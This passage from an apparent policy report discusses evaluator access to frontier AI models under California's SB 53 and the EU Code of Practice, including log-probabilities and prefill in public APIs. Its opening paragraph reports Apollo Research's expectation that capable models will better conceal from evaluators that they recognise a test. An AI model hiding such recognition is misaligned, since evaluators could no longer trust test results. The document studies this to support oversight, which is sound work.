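Apollo Research (2026) gives a newer reason for white-box access. Evaluators mainly read a model's reasoning to detect whether it has recognised a test, and Apollo expects more capable models to be better at concealing that recognition. The model's internals might still show it, though evaluators would need reliable methods for interpreting them.

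### What US rules add

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't specify what access those evaluators should have, so a company could meet this requirement by reporting a test in which evaluators had access only to text.

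Mandatory audits wouldn't necessarily improve technical access. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework by reading documents and interviewing staff, without prompting the model. An audit law would improve access only if it required tests of the model itself and stated what the auditor may see or control.

### Could these rules change the public API?

The European rules are much more likely to change private arrangements than public APIs. A signatory can give a few approved evaluators log-probabilities through a private connection and keep the feature off for everyone else. The Commission's powers likewise give access only to the Commission and the experts it appoints.

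Parts of the Code may encourage companies to restrict their public APIs. It lists restricting API access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure, and limiting output rates as a way to protect a model's parameters. The elicitation rule could have a similar effect, because if removing prefill makes an attacker less capable, the company has less to test for in scenarios that involve the public API.

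The Code also gives companies some incentive, though a weaker one, to offer token probabilities publicly. It requires reproducible evaluations and lists the use of public APIs as one way to achieve this. A test that relies on private token probabilities is harder for others to repeat. But a company can instead give the AI Office its data and code, so it doesn't have to restore a public feature.

A company that has built a way to return log-probabilities to evaluators could also offer them to more people with little extra work. But any reason it had for withholding them from customers would still apply, and the rules don't require the company to disclose it.

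This leaves out researchers whom neither a provider nor the Commission selects. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing. In the 2025 joint test of AI agents by national safety institutes, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks and translated test data, but there is no record of it running the models. Groups without special access depend on public APIs and open-weight models, so they lose the most when a provider withdraws log-probabilities or prefill.
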